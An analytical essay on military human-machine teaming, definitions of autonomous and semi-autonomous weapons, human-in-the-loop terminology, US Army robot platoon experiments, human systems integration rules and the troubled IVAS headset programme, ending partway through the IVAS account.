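# Human-machine teaming and how far human-centred design limits military automation

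## What do human-machine teaming, human-centred design and autonomy mean in an armed force?

In human-machine teaming, people and machines work interdependently on a shared task, each adjusting to what the other does. Human-centred design means building a system around the abilities, limits and needs of its users, and testing it with them throughout. Armed forces want both, but the two can conflict because teaming usually gives machines more to do, while human-centred design starts from what people can manage.

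Machines took over parts of fighting long before AI weapons became a concern. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes the German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two hydrophones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. By 2015 at least 30 countries had, or were developing, defensive systems that could shoot down incoming missiles or rockets while a person supervised. Software has since begun to search for targets and fly combat aircraft. For more than a decade, states have met under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss how to regulate weapons that attack without a person's approval. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), states at the November 2026 conference in Geneva agreed only to continue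 the talks for another two years.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a person used to do or could do. Autonomy is narrower: it is a machine's capacity to choose among actions, within set bounds, after someone has started it. Simple cruise control is automation because the system holds a speed the driver picks. A self-driving car also has autonomy because the passenger picks only the destination, and the car's software determines when to brake, wait or change lanes.

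Scharre and Horowitz describe a common scale that draws the line differently. It runs from "automatic" devices with a simple mechanical response, such as a trip wire, through rule-based "automated" systems, to "autonomous" ones whose behaviour nobody could predict by reading the code. A self-driving car falls in the middle. More usefully, they distinguish between a machine's complexity, the control a person keeps over it, and the task it performs. A landmine and a toaster both work by a simple switch, with no person involved once they are set, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the task. Any question about whether a machine is autonomous therefore needs to specify the task.

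Anews points out that many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot may make every decision about force, and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

For weapons, the most important task is choosing what to attack. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive whose definitions are used well beyond the Pentagon, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

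The radar-guided air-to-air missile is a familiar semi-autonomous weapon. At long range the pilot does not see the enemy aircraft and relies on computer-processed data, mostly from radar, to decide whether to attack. In one mode of use, the missile then flies to a point in space, turns on its seeker and homes in on whatever it finds there that fits its parameters. The pilot has to arrange the shot so that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's view when it turns on. The missile is therefore semi-autonomous partly because of the pilot's technique.

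The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives into a target when it finds one. Scharre and Horowitz describe it searching a wide area for enemy radars. The people who launch it know what kind of target it will hit, but not which one. That makes the Harpy autonomous, although it dates from the early 1990s.

The boundary between the two categories depends on how narrowly the operator has specified the target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a difficult case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition does not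 settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how it is used. Anduril, an American arms maker, sells a drone called the Altius that can find, track and attack a target by itself. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. If so, users are operating a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, as Just Security puts it. Different orders could allow the same hardware to attack without an operator's decision.

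International wording has moved close to American wording. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) characterises such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In September 2026, Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the convention's 128 states parties had agreed on the basic elements of a definition.

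### In, on and out of the loop

Officers and officials more often describe the human role in terms of a "loop", a decision cycle that ends in action. The table shows the three positions beside the US categories, with systems that Scharre and Horowitz place in each. The matches for the first two positions roughly follow Just Security.

| Position | What the person does | Closest US category | Familiar system |
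|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action | Semi-autonomous | Air-to-air homing missile |
| On the loop | Watches and can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | Patriot air defence in its supervised automatic mode |
| Out of the loop | Does not supervise in real time | Autonomous, without supervision | Harpy |

Whether a person is in or out of the loop depends on which task the loop covers, so these labels are not properties of a machine. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, a widely used American air-to-air missile. The pilot is out of the loop if the loop is the calculation of the best course to the target, which the missile does itself, but in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision to fire at that target.

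Whether people are in, on or out of the loop can also change over time, even when the weapon stays the same. The Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile has a communications link through which controllers can redirect it in flight. An officer is in the loop when approving the target and the launch. During the flight, the controllers are on the loop because they can step in. If the link fails, they are out of the loop.

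People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a person is on the loop or out of it. The US Air Force is developing a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter and takes general instructions from the fighter's pilot. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it tempting to describe that pilot as on the loop, but notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of it.

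DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase "in the loop". His stronger reason is that it doesn't distinguish an operator who understands the situation from one who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The Army's C-RAM gun, for example, detects, tracks and fires on incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator has a very short window to certify the target. That operator counts as in the loop either way. DiNapoli would replace the phrase with "meaningful human control", a standard that is itself disputed. The loop terms are still handy shorthand if the speaker names the function and the moment, though they identify only a person's place in the process, not whether that person can do anything useful there.

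### Teams, tools and collaborators

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the London defence institute RUSI and the American non-profit SCSP, distinguishes a human-machine team from a soldier with a rifle by a feedback loop that alters the behaviour of both sides. For example, operators who send an uncrewed aircraft into contested airspace under particular rules of engagement limit what it does. The aircraft classifies possible targets without their help, and its reports change what they do next. Artillery has no such loop, because the gun generates no information or behaviour of its own for the gunners to take into account. They know what it can do and can predict the result, barring faults and miscalculations.

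The guide also distinguishes teaming from human-machine collaboration. It uses "collaboration" for thinking, especially making decisions, as when a planning staff works with software. It uses "teaming" for carrying out complex tasks in physical space, as when a squad clears a building with a robot. According to the guide, though, the most advanced applications will include both.

Others prefer the wider term "teaming", which includes collaboration. Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) urges the Pentagon to count software with no physical form as a teammate. It cites Project Maven, a US programme that picks out objects and people of interest in imagery so that analysts know where to look first. It breaks a team down into the humans, the machines, their interactions and the interfaces they use to interact. The wider usage is better for a question about human limits,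 since an analyst at a screen can fall behind a machine as easily as a soldier steering a robot can.

Kaushal and colleagues reserve the term "full autonomy" for systems that make decisions with no human involvement beyond design and initiation, so that human and machine are no longer interdependent. A team may still contain autonomous components, and Kaushal and colleagues expect teaming to help forces move towards greater autonomy, because it lets them test machines and learn to trust or distrust them. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe AI agents that are moving from analysing information towards directing parts of the team's work.

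### Designing for people and designing a force

Human-centred design is meant to prevent accidents like the one on 21 August 2017, when the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait and ten sailors died. The Navy's first investigation blamed the crew for complacency, over-confidence and poor knowledge of their systems. DiNapoli recounts that the US National Transportation Safety Board also looked at the bridge equipment. The crew were running a fairly new touch-screen system for steering and thrust in a backup manual mode, which allowed other stations to take over the steering unilaterally. Control passed inadvertently from the helm to a second station, which confused the crew, and the ship turned into the tanker's path.

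The board concluded that the design had made the crew's errors more likely. A later Navy investigation acknowledged that designers tend to add automation for economic reasons, such as reducing crew size, without considering its effect on operators who trained on older equipment.

A clearer display, more training, or a mode that kept other stations from taking the helm might have been enough, so this story does not prove that the ship had too much automation. In human-centred design, the whole arrangement should suit its users, and there is often more than one way to achieve this. For weapons, the Department of Defense asks, among other things, for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

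Force design means deciding what units, people and equipment a future force will have and how to organise them. These decisions shape an operator's job years before anyone designs a screen. Kaushal and colleagues cite the US Navy's 2022 plan, which included 373 crewed ships and about 150 uncrewed vessels. A navy that commits to such a mix has partly decided how many machines each sailor must look after.

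### Three invented units

An air-defence crew of four soldiers might guard an airfield with a radar, a fire-control computer and a battery of interceptors. If eight missiles appear 40 seconds away and the crew must approve each shot in turn, taking ten seconds each time, they can deal with only four. In automatic mode, the computer launches at anything that fits rules the crew accepted beforehand, while they watch and can halt it. The crew is then "on the loop", with no more time to think than before. Scharre and Horowitz observe that supervisors of real systems of this type may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, though they can stop the system from continuing.

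The second unit is an infantry platoon with thirty soldiers, six small drones and two ground robots, one carrying ammunition and the other a machine gun. The drones steer around trees without supervision. A corporal watches their video as they search a village and can call them back. The platoon leader approves every shot from the armed robot. People are therefore out of the loop for steering, on the loop for the search and in the loop for firing, all at the same time. If the corporal is wounded, somebody else has to watch the video while also fighting.

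The third is a headquarters cell, where nobody handles a weapon. An intelligence officer, a lawyer and an artillery officer work with a decision support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends targets or plans but leaves the formal decision to a person. It recommends 80 targets in a twelve-hour shift, which gives the officers nine minutes for each if they do nothing else. The Department of Defense exempts systems that are not weapon systems from its weapons directive, so the categories "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" barely apply to this software, even though a person is in the loop for every strike.

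Real headquarters may not keep that arrangement. The April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine envisages a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

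A designer who takes human limits seriously could restrict the air-defence system to a pace and a set of targets that its crew of four soldiers can still judge. Or the designer could accept that nobody can judge eight missiles in 40 seconds, and give the whole job to the machine. Both designs respect human limits, but they lead to very different weapons. Can a rule that equipment must suit people also limit what the equipment does alone?

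## Does a force built around people automate differently from one built around equipment?

A force built around people can automate differently from one built around equipment, but the US Army has also used the principle of building around people as a reason to buy robots. Both uses of the principle assume that an army consists of people supported by equipment, while a navy or an air force consists of ships or aircraft that people operate.

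American troops tease each other that the Air Force "mans equipment" while the Army "equips men". In *Equipping our Airmen*, Little (2014) remembers hearing this in about 1998 from a retired Army father-in-law who treated it as common knowledge. As an Air Force squadron commander, Little found the line insulting but partly true.

The saying describes an order of planning. Navy planners start with the ship, count the stations aboard and train people to fill them, while infantry planners start with the squad and ask what its members can carry, understand and keep working. Automation therefore affects the two kinds of force differently. An air force that takes the pilot out of an aircraft still has the aircraft, which no longer needs a cockpit or puts a pilot at risk, but an army that takes the soldiers out of a squad has removed the people its equipment was meant to support.

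The belief predates the late 1990s and was tied to competition for money. In the 1950s President Eisenhower's administration relied on nuclear weapons and air power and cut the Army, whose leaders objected loudly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army's Atomic Dilemma* (1956), written from the Air Force's side of the dispute, mocks the services' budget requests. It describes the Air Force claiming each spring that air power would decide the next war, the Navy claiming that victory depended on open sea lanes, and each concluding that it needed more money.

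The Army's position in this "man versus machine" debate was that soldiers have to enter and occupy a battlefield to control it, and that no invention was likely to change this. The Army historian S. L. A. Marshall had already made a purer version of the case in *The Mobility of One Man* (1949), an essay republished by the military history site The Regimental Rogue. Marshall thought an army's mobility came more from its will to fight and its leadership than from its technical equipment. The Army had a budget to defend and so had a motive to make such claims, but that doesn't make them false. Army planners asked for research on how to select soldiers, train them and match equipment to their aptitudes, rather than concluding that they needed fewer machines.

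The saying describes whole services poorly, though it fits infantry and aircrew much better. Much of the Army operates equipment just as a warship's crew does, including its tank crews, artillery batteries, helicopter units and boat crews. The Air Force also has ground troops who guard its bases.

A machine with no crew on board can still need people to operate it. Watling (2024), in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, describes an outing with a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit in June 2022. The unit's camera drone was autonomous, but getting it over the Russian positions took a convoy with eight people, who drove into no-man's land, set up communications equipment and stayed there for hours. One outing with one type of drone can't settle how many soldiers an automated army needs, but it does show that the people supporting an "uncrewed" machine may be in nearly as much danger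 as the crew of a vehicle.

### Two conclusions from one principle

One argument for limiting automation is based on trust. Soldiers in combat rely only on equipment they trust, and they trust only what they can predict and stop. A machine that makes more of its own decisions is harder to predict. An army that puts its soldiers first should therefore limit the decisions it leaves to machines.

The claim about prediction is the weak one, because people come to trust plenty of equipment they can't explain once it has worked for long enough. If soldiers treat robots the same way, distrust will delay automation only until the machines become reliable. Soldiers may also trust a machine they shouldn't, so their acceptance is poor evidence that a weapon is safe.

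Another argument is that units need people because machines cannot hold the ground an army takes or answer for the force it used. The Army's guidance of October 2026, *How the Army Fights*, makes this argument. According to Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026), the guidance says that only ground manoeuvre can seize and secure what an enemy holds, and that no technology can replace soldiers' judgment, discipline and courage.

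Even if all of that is true, it only sets a minimum number of people. A company could keep a hundred soldiers to hold a village and use robots for all the shooting as it advances. Responsibility restricts automation more, because a commander who answers for an attack needs some control over it. How much control is a question for law and policy, and a preference for soldiers over equipment doesn't answer it.

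The same concern for soldiers also supports automating some of their work. Soldiers' lives and stamina are among an army's most valuable resources, and meeting the enemy first, clearing mines and carrying heavy loads use them up quickly. An army that cares about its people should give these jobs to machines where machines can do them.

In October 2023, Christine Wormuth, then Army Secretary, launched "human-machine integrated formations", units that mix soldiers with robots. *U.S. Army wants robots, not humans, making first contact* (Taylor, 2023) reports that she wanted robots always to make first contact with the enemy, so that soldiers could concentrate on value-based decisions, accepting risk and the art of command.

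This argument is much stronger for some jobs than for others. A robot that carries ammunition requires few judgments about force, but one that makes first contact may have to shoot, and someone must decide what it is looking at. Wormuth's division of labour works as long as a soldier can make that decision from a distance. If the radio link fails, the commander must either stop the robot or let it make the decision itself. Someone who puts people first could defend either order, because stopping the robot keeps the judgment with soldiers, while letting it decide exposes fewer of them to danger.

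### Eighteen soldiers and their robots

A month before Wormuth's speech, the Army picked an infantry company at Fort Moore, Georgia, to form its first platoon of this kind. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes the platoon's first ten months. All 18 members were infantry soldiers, with four in the headquarters, five in an air section and nine in a ground section.

The ground section had three robots called ORIGIN, load-carrying vehicles rebuilt to take other equipment, usually a remotely controlled machine gun. Each needed two soldiers, one to operate the vehicle and one to lead the team and fire the gun. Two more soldiers operated unarmed robot dogs that scouted ahead, and flew small drones when the dogs were idle. A staff sergeant led the section. A machine-gun team on foot usually has two or three members, so the robots moved the gunners away from their guns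 but didn't much reduce the number of soldiers needed. The robot dogs' operators were not always kept at a distance. When a rifle squad had to clear a building, the operators went in with it to tell the squad what was behind a wall or up a flight of stairs.

The air section flew a reconnaissance drone, an armed drone that could drop up to four munitions, and loitering munitions. The section had to stop to launch an aircraft, but could then drive on while soldiers controlled the aircraft from their vehicle. Soldiers steered most of the platoon's machines remotely or set waypoints for them, so the exercises tested remote control far more than autonomy.

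Learning to use the equipment was the easy part. With initial help from manufacturers' representatives and trainers from an Army laboratory, soldiers were proficient within a week and mastered the systems, including troubleshooting, in about two. Young and Winstead do not say who made the heavier repairs or how often the robots broke down. Both matter for a unit that would have to fight far from any manufacturer.

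The platoon then fought mock battles against opponents free to choose their own tactics, ending in March 2024 at the National Training Center in California. The air section had "tremendous success", destroying whole platoons and armoured vehicles before soldiers fired a shot. The ground robots drew fire away from soldiers but still needed to be tougher, run longer on their power supply and work further from their operators. These judgments come from inside the Army's experimentation effort, without counts of losses or a comparison with an ordinary platoon facing the same enemy. They make it plausible that robots can take first contact, but they don't show how many lives that would save.

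The most revealing problem was that soldiers in the leading rifle platoon often opened fire before the ground robots could absorb the first contact. The soldiers may have needed more practice, or the robots may have been too slow for the fight. Either way, the robots could take the risk only if the soldiers held back.

Most of the unit's recommendations would give people more to manage:

- Keep the platoon together as a specialist unit within an infantry battalion where possible, because splitting the air and ground sections works less well.
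- Choose its members carefully, from any military trade, and give them airspace and radio frequencies to train with as well as land.
- Plan for three front lines (aerial robots, ground robots and soldiers), which move at different speeds.
- Manage frequencies at every level from platoon to brigade, so that radios, drones and robots do not jam one another.
- Add an aircraft whose only job is to relay signals between operators and ground robots.

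An Army office later planned to field the first such platoon in fiscal year 2027, hoping to reduce troops' physical and mental burden, according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. The experimental platoon provides some evidence that the machines reduce the physical burden. But it suggests that they increase the mental burden, at least for leaders, who had more machines, frequencies and airspace to think about than before.

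### What soldiers asked for

Soldiers who attended events with these machines did not reject them outright. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) presents questionnaires that an Army weapons laboratory gave out at demonstrations, mock battles, engineering events and live firings between December 2023 and September 2024. In the questionnaire on lethal autonomous weapons, 88 soldiers answered 15 questions in their own words, as advice to engineers developing fully autonomous armaments.

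They mostly wanted such weapons at company level or higher, where experienced leaders could oversee them and lend them to platoons as needed. They saw uses in scouting, covering fire, carrying supplies and casualties, and clearing dangerous routes. They also accepted sending armed robots ahead to make first contact, as Wormuth wanted. They generally preferred machines that support soldiers to machines that replace them.

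Soldiers most often asked for weapons that are simple to use, reliable and don't slow the unit down. They also asked for kill switches, emergency stops and a display of what the system was doing. As one said, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". They preferred joysticks and console-style controllers to voice commands, which they doubted would work in the chaos of battle.

These soldiers were at robotics events, so they may like robots more than other soldiers do, and the question of whether anyone should build such weapons was already settled for them. Mezzacappa reports themes but not how many soldiers raised each one, so we can't use the answers to estimate what share of an army would refuse to fight beside an autonomous weapon. Two further questionnaires covered how confident an AI system would have to be before a soldier acted on its output, but only 22 and 10 people answered them,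 too few to base a threshold on.

The soldiers' answers about lethal force are the most useful because they conflict. They wanted to control it without the control being burdensome. Like the invented air-defence crew, they would have to choose between approving each shot and accepting rules beforehand. A designer who took all 88 answers seriously would have to rule out a weapon that nobody can stop, but could still build one that picks its own targets.

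### The turn of autumn 2026

By 2026 the Army had to decide whether to spread its robots among existing units or build new units around them. In November 2025 it had turned 600 paratroopers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade in Europe into a specialised drone battalion, which built its own drones and studied lessons from Ukraine. The Los Angeles Times' *Army will shut down a unit in Europe* (2026) reported in August that General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, had ordered the battalion back to ordinary infantry work under a "back-to-basics" policy.

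Four members of Congress from both parties objected to the Army's closure of a specialised drone unit. They argued in a letter that warfare was changing faster than a conventional unit could adapt, so the Army needed a specialised unit to learn from Ukraine (Military Times, *The Army shut down a specialized drone unit*, 2026).

Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026) reports the opposing view of Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of US Army forces in Europe and Africa. Norrie said Ukraine and Russia had created whole brigades and services for uncrewed systems, but the US Army preferred to decentralise so that every unit learned faster. It aimed to get one-way attack drones down to the squad. This is close to "equipping the person" in its old sense, and it puts more automation in soldiers' hands. The lawmakers had a point about expertise, though, because a squad that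 also has to patrol, dig and guard has less time to master drones than a battalion that does nothing else.

The Pentagon then moved towards specialised organisations on a far larger scale. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general, as Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported. In April he was still promising a smaller "sub-unified" command, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026).

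Project Agincourt is an interim effort meant to prepare the way. Its leaders are Owen West, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. It is named after the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat a heavily armoured French one. In his memo, Hegseth draws the lesson that large numbers of cheap, precise weapons now threaten expensive ships and aircraft. The longbow is an awkward precedent for automation because archers needed years of practice to use it well.

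The target date for the command is 1 October 2027. According to National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law, but the special budget and buying powers Hegseth described may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a rival version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own career fields and the authority to run operational tests.

In a memo the next day, acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered a new command for autonomous systems, according to Army Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). He told planners to work out how to fit these systems into at least six types of unit, including armour, artillery and engineers, and to add drone and robotics specialists to all applicable units. He also wanted buyers to prioritise several types of autonomous system for fielding by fiscal year 2028, including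 artillery, combat vehicles and obstacle-clearing equipment.

Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army’s FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command* lists the first trials, including an autonomous artillery battery and watercraft company in one corps (a formation of several divisions), an armoured reconnaissance company in another and an obstacle-breaching company in a third. In Korea, the Eighth Army will pair crewed and uncrewed helicopters, and the pilots will directly control the uncrewed aircraft's sensors.

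### A reversal or an application?

There is a good case that this reverses the old principle. An "autonomous breaching company" is defined by its machines. The Army will train and assign robotics technicians because the machines need them, which amounts to manning the equipment. Hegseth also measures success partly in hardware. According to Military Times' *Recap* (2026), the Pentagon wants to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions and is asking for roughly $50 billion to help.

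The defence of this automation is that machines will do jobs that get soldiers killed. Opening a path through a minefield under fire is one of the most dangerous tasks on a battlefield, and a robot that does it protects engineers as Wormuth intended. *How the Army Fights* also calls for autonomous vehicles, aircraft and boats to deliver supplies through dangerous areas with fewer people exposed. Users also have some say in the technology. In a recent trial at Fort Bragg, soldiers planned routes for small drones and flew them in support of an obstacle breach, while the Army and its suppliers collected their feedback.

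Both readings are partly right, because they concern different decisions. The Army still chooses what to automate largely by asking which jobs endanger or exhaust soldiers, but in its new formations it has begun to choose the machine first and then organise people around it. The people-first principle has influenced what the Army automates first more than it has limited how far automation may go. The early priorities are carrying loads, clearing mines and making first contact with the enemy.

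A shortage of soldiers may restrain the Army more than the principle of human-centred design does. *How the Army Fights* assumes that total troop numbers will stay constant and that the base budget will not grow in real terms, according to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026). If so, the Army must take every new robotics specialist from another job. Machines that need two soldiers each, like the gun robots at Fort Moore, would soon use up the infantry they are supposed to protect. That gives planners a strong reason to want more autonomous robots, which need less attention.

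In a letter of 19 October reported by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts, and that commanders must be able to use the systems in combat. This is a demanding test of the weapons, and it could reveal that soldiers can't operate a machine. But it doesn't directly measure the strain on operators, and a system could do well in a three-day exercise at a pace they couldn't keep up for a month.

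## What do the rules on fitting equipment to people require, and are they followed?

American rules require managers of weapons programmes to consider the strain on operators, and much else about them, long before that strain shows up in an exercise. Managers follow the rules unevenly, and even a manager who follows them fully may automate a great deal.

The US Army turned the principle of equipping the person into a procedure in the 1980s, when it created MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration). Under MANPRINT, the Army was to work out how many soldiers a new system would need, and what abilities and training they would need, while engineers could still change the design. The Pentagon now calls this work human systems integration (HSI) across all the services. HSI is the engineering and management process a programme uses to account for the people who operate, maintain and support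 a system.

The main rule is DoD Instruction 5000.95, from April 2022. It makes programme managers responsible for human systems integration (HSI) from the first user requirements until the system's disposal, according to the Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022). They must use data on human performance when they trade one design goal against another, and must include HSI specialists in the groups that write the programme's documents.

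### Seven domains and one robot

The table applies the seven domains of HSI to an imaginary robot vehicle armed with a machine gun, much like the vehicles the Army tried at Fort Moore.

| Domain | A question about the robot |
|---|---|
| Manpower | How many soldiers does it take to drive it, fire the gun, repair it and teach others to use it? |
| Personnel | Will the Army have enough people with the aptitude and eyesight for the job? |
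| Training | How long does an operator take to become competent, and how fast does the skill fade? |
| Human factors engineering | Can a tired soldier in gloves read the screen at night and tell where the gun is pointing? |
| Habitability | Can the operators work for a whole shift in the vehicle they control it from? |
| Safety and occupational health | Could the robot injure a soldier who is changing its battery? |
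| Force protection and survivability | How close to the enemy must the operators be, and could they mistake their own troops for a target? |

Habitability looks irrelevant to a vehicle with no crew until someone asks where its operators sit.

The domains also affect one another. If the Army cuts the robot's team from two soldiers to one, it saves a position, but the remaining soldier has to both watch the route and aim the gun. That soldier may need more training or an aptitude fewer people have. Alternatively, the robot could drive itself.

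### Why the aim can favour automation

The official goal of HSI is to get the best "total system performance" at the lowest "total ownership cost", where the system includes its people as well as its hardware and software. Including people makes sense, because a gun that soldiers cannot aim performs badly however well it is engineered. But people are expensive, and the goal includes no preference for leaving work to them.

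Suppose a battalion has 12 of these robots with two operators each, or 24 soldiers. Software that handles the driving might cut that to 12. Even with three extra technicians, the battalion would save nine positions every year. An HSI analysis would favour the software if the robots fight as well as before. It would favour the larger team if lone operators start missing targets or the Army can't recruit the technicians. The choice depends on test results and costs, so it makes sense to test early.

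The guidebook explicitly recommends automation as one way to reduce the work of operators and maintainers. It advises that programme documents should specify the human role, and its examples of possible requirements include "human in control", "manual override" and "completely autonomous operations". It also warns against designs that demand more ability than the intended users have. Giving the task to the machine would meet that condition, as it would for the invented air-defence crew.

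The rules limit automation in one useful way. A manager who relies on new technology to shrink a crew should have alternative designs ready in case the technology falls short. This doesn't guard against automation that works well but leaves people with little to decide. Separate rules cover the interfaces of autonomous weapons.

### Human Readiness Levels

Until August 2025 the Pentagon had no standard way to measure how far a programme had got with this work. It then adopted the Human Readiness Level scale, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). Engineers already rated a technology's progress with Technology Readiness Levels, which NASA devised in the 1970s. The new scale is a counterpart that rates how ready a system is for people to use safely and effectively. Level 1 is basic research on human abilities and behaviour, the middle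 levels involve trials of design concepts and prototypes, and level 9 means people have used the system successfully in real operations.

The two scores should rise together. If the robot is at technology level 7 but human level 4, its prototype works outdoors, but the work on its operators has only reached models and trials of separate tasks. That gap is a reason for a programme manager to delay, and a sceptical reviewer can cite it.

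The Pentagon's announcement sets no minimum score for starting production, so a low score stops a programme only if someone with authority over the money acts on it. A high score doesn't imply much human control, since a fully autonomous weapon could reach level 9 if soldiers could safely prepare, launch and maintain it.

### Ten software programmes

The Pentagon's rules bind its own managers, who must write them into contracts. SAE International's *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) lists what a contractor should do in numbered requirements, which the buyer can tailor to each contract. Britain's Ministry of Defence calls the work "human factors integration" and sets it out in Defence Standard 00-251, which similarly applies to contractors through their contracts. The British list of domains includes social and organisational factors, which the American list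 does not cover separately.

Tailoring is sensible because fitting a radio to its users takes less work than fitting a warship, but it also lets a hurried buyer skip most of that work. In *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, a study for the Naval Postgraduate School, Ratanaphruks (2026) scored ten American software programmes, most from the Army, to estimate how much of the work such programmes do.

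Each programme received scores on five equally weighted dimensions. Four covered how the military bought and built the software, including the acquisition route, the kind of contractor and the development methods. The fifth covered results, such as official test findings, user satisfaction and cancellations tied to poor usability. All the evidence came from public sources such as press releases, government reports and articles.

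Programmes that used newer, faster acquisition routes and software-minded contractors generally scored higher, while those that began before the 2020s tended to do worse. The top group included TITAN, an Army ground station for targeting intelligence, and KRADOS, an Air Force planning tool. Programmes with higher scores on the first four dimensions also tended to have better results.

The artillery software AFATDS was an exception. Its contractors were more traditional, but the results were good, which Ratanaphruks credits to its MANPRINT specialists and the soldiers who gave feedback throughout development. Traditional contractors can evidently fit equipment to people well if they are required to.

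The first finding is weaker than it looks because Ratanaphruks had no direct measure of human factors work and inferred it partly from the acquisition route. Programmes on a modern route get points for being on it, which raises their scores whether or not they did more human factors work. The link between the first four scores and the results is better evidence, but it rests on only ten programmes, and the newest have had less time to accumulate bad reports. Ratanaphruks says that the study finds associations, not causes.

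One of the top scores, given jointly to the Army's IVAS headset and its successor, also looks premature. According to an accompanying note, the score for results would probably have been lower before a new contractor took over. Less than two months after the scoring, Task & Purpose reported that this contractor had not yet produced a prototype of the successor.

Ratanaphruks gives three likely explanations for the gap between policy and practice, taken from earlier research rather than from the scores:

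- **Contracts.** If a request for bids doesn't mention human factors, a company that pays for them anyway risks losing to a cheaper rival.
- **Timing.** Programmes often consult users around a few formal reviews, which is too slow for software that changes constantly.
- **Organisation.** Traditional defence firms tend to put human factors engineers in departments that check compliance, while commercial software firms have designers working beside developers every day.

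Contracts seem to be the strongest explanation, because they also account for why decades of policy changed so little. Slow feedback can't have been the main problem with IVAS, because the program had regular contact with soldiers for years.

### The IVAS headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System was a military version of Microsoft's HoloLens goggles. It would have shown infantry soldiers navigation data, thermal and low-light images, and the view from their own weapon sight. In November 2018 the Army signed an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $22 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026).

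The Army meant the headset programme to be a model of human-centred design. Its officials held user studies, "user juries" and larger field events called Soldier Touch Points, and planned to tie the programme's success to whether soldiers accepted the headset. In December 2020, after the third round of testing, the Pentagon allowed the Army to buy up to 10,000 of the next version, on condition that it fixed the problems soldiers had found. Tests in April and July 2021 revealed enough problems that the Army postponed its main trial from September 2021 to May 2022.

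A month before the trial, the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that the Army had surveyed soldiers and changed the design in response, but had never decided how much acceptance was enough. Army policy didn't require it to. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on goggles that soldiers might not want to use. The Army replied that its regulations already covered acceptance through measures of effectiveness and suitability, but the auditors pointed out that those measures had no clear thresholds for IVAS.

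The trial took place at Fort Bragg in May and June 2022. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, described it in that year's edition of *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. Infantry soldiers carried out two 72-hour company missions with IVAS and one with their usual equipment. They also used both on three firing ranges, by day and by night. The company performed its missions better with the usual equipment. On the range where soldiers moved in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them.

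Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headaches, eyestrain or neck strain. Among those who felt discomfort, more than 80% had symptoms within three hours, according to a testing office summary reported by Stars and Stripes (2022). Three company missions are too few to measure how much worse the headset was, but the missions, the shooting and the complaints were all evidence that it was worse.

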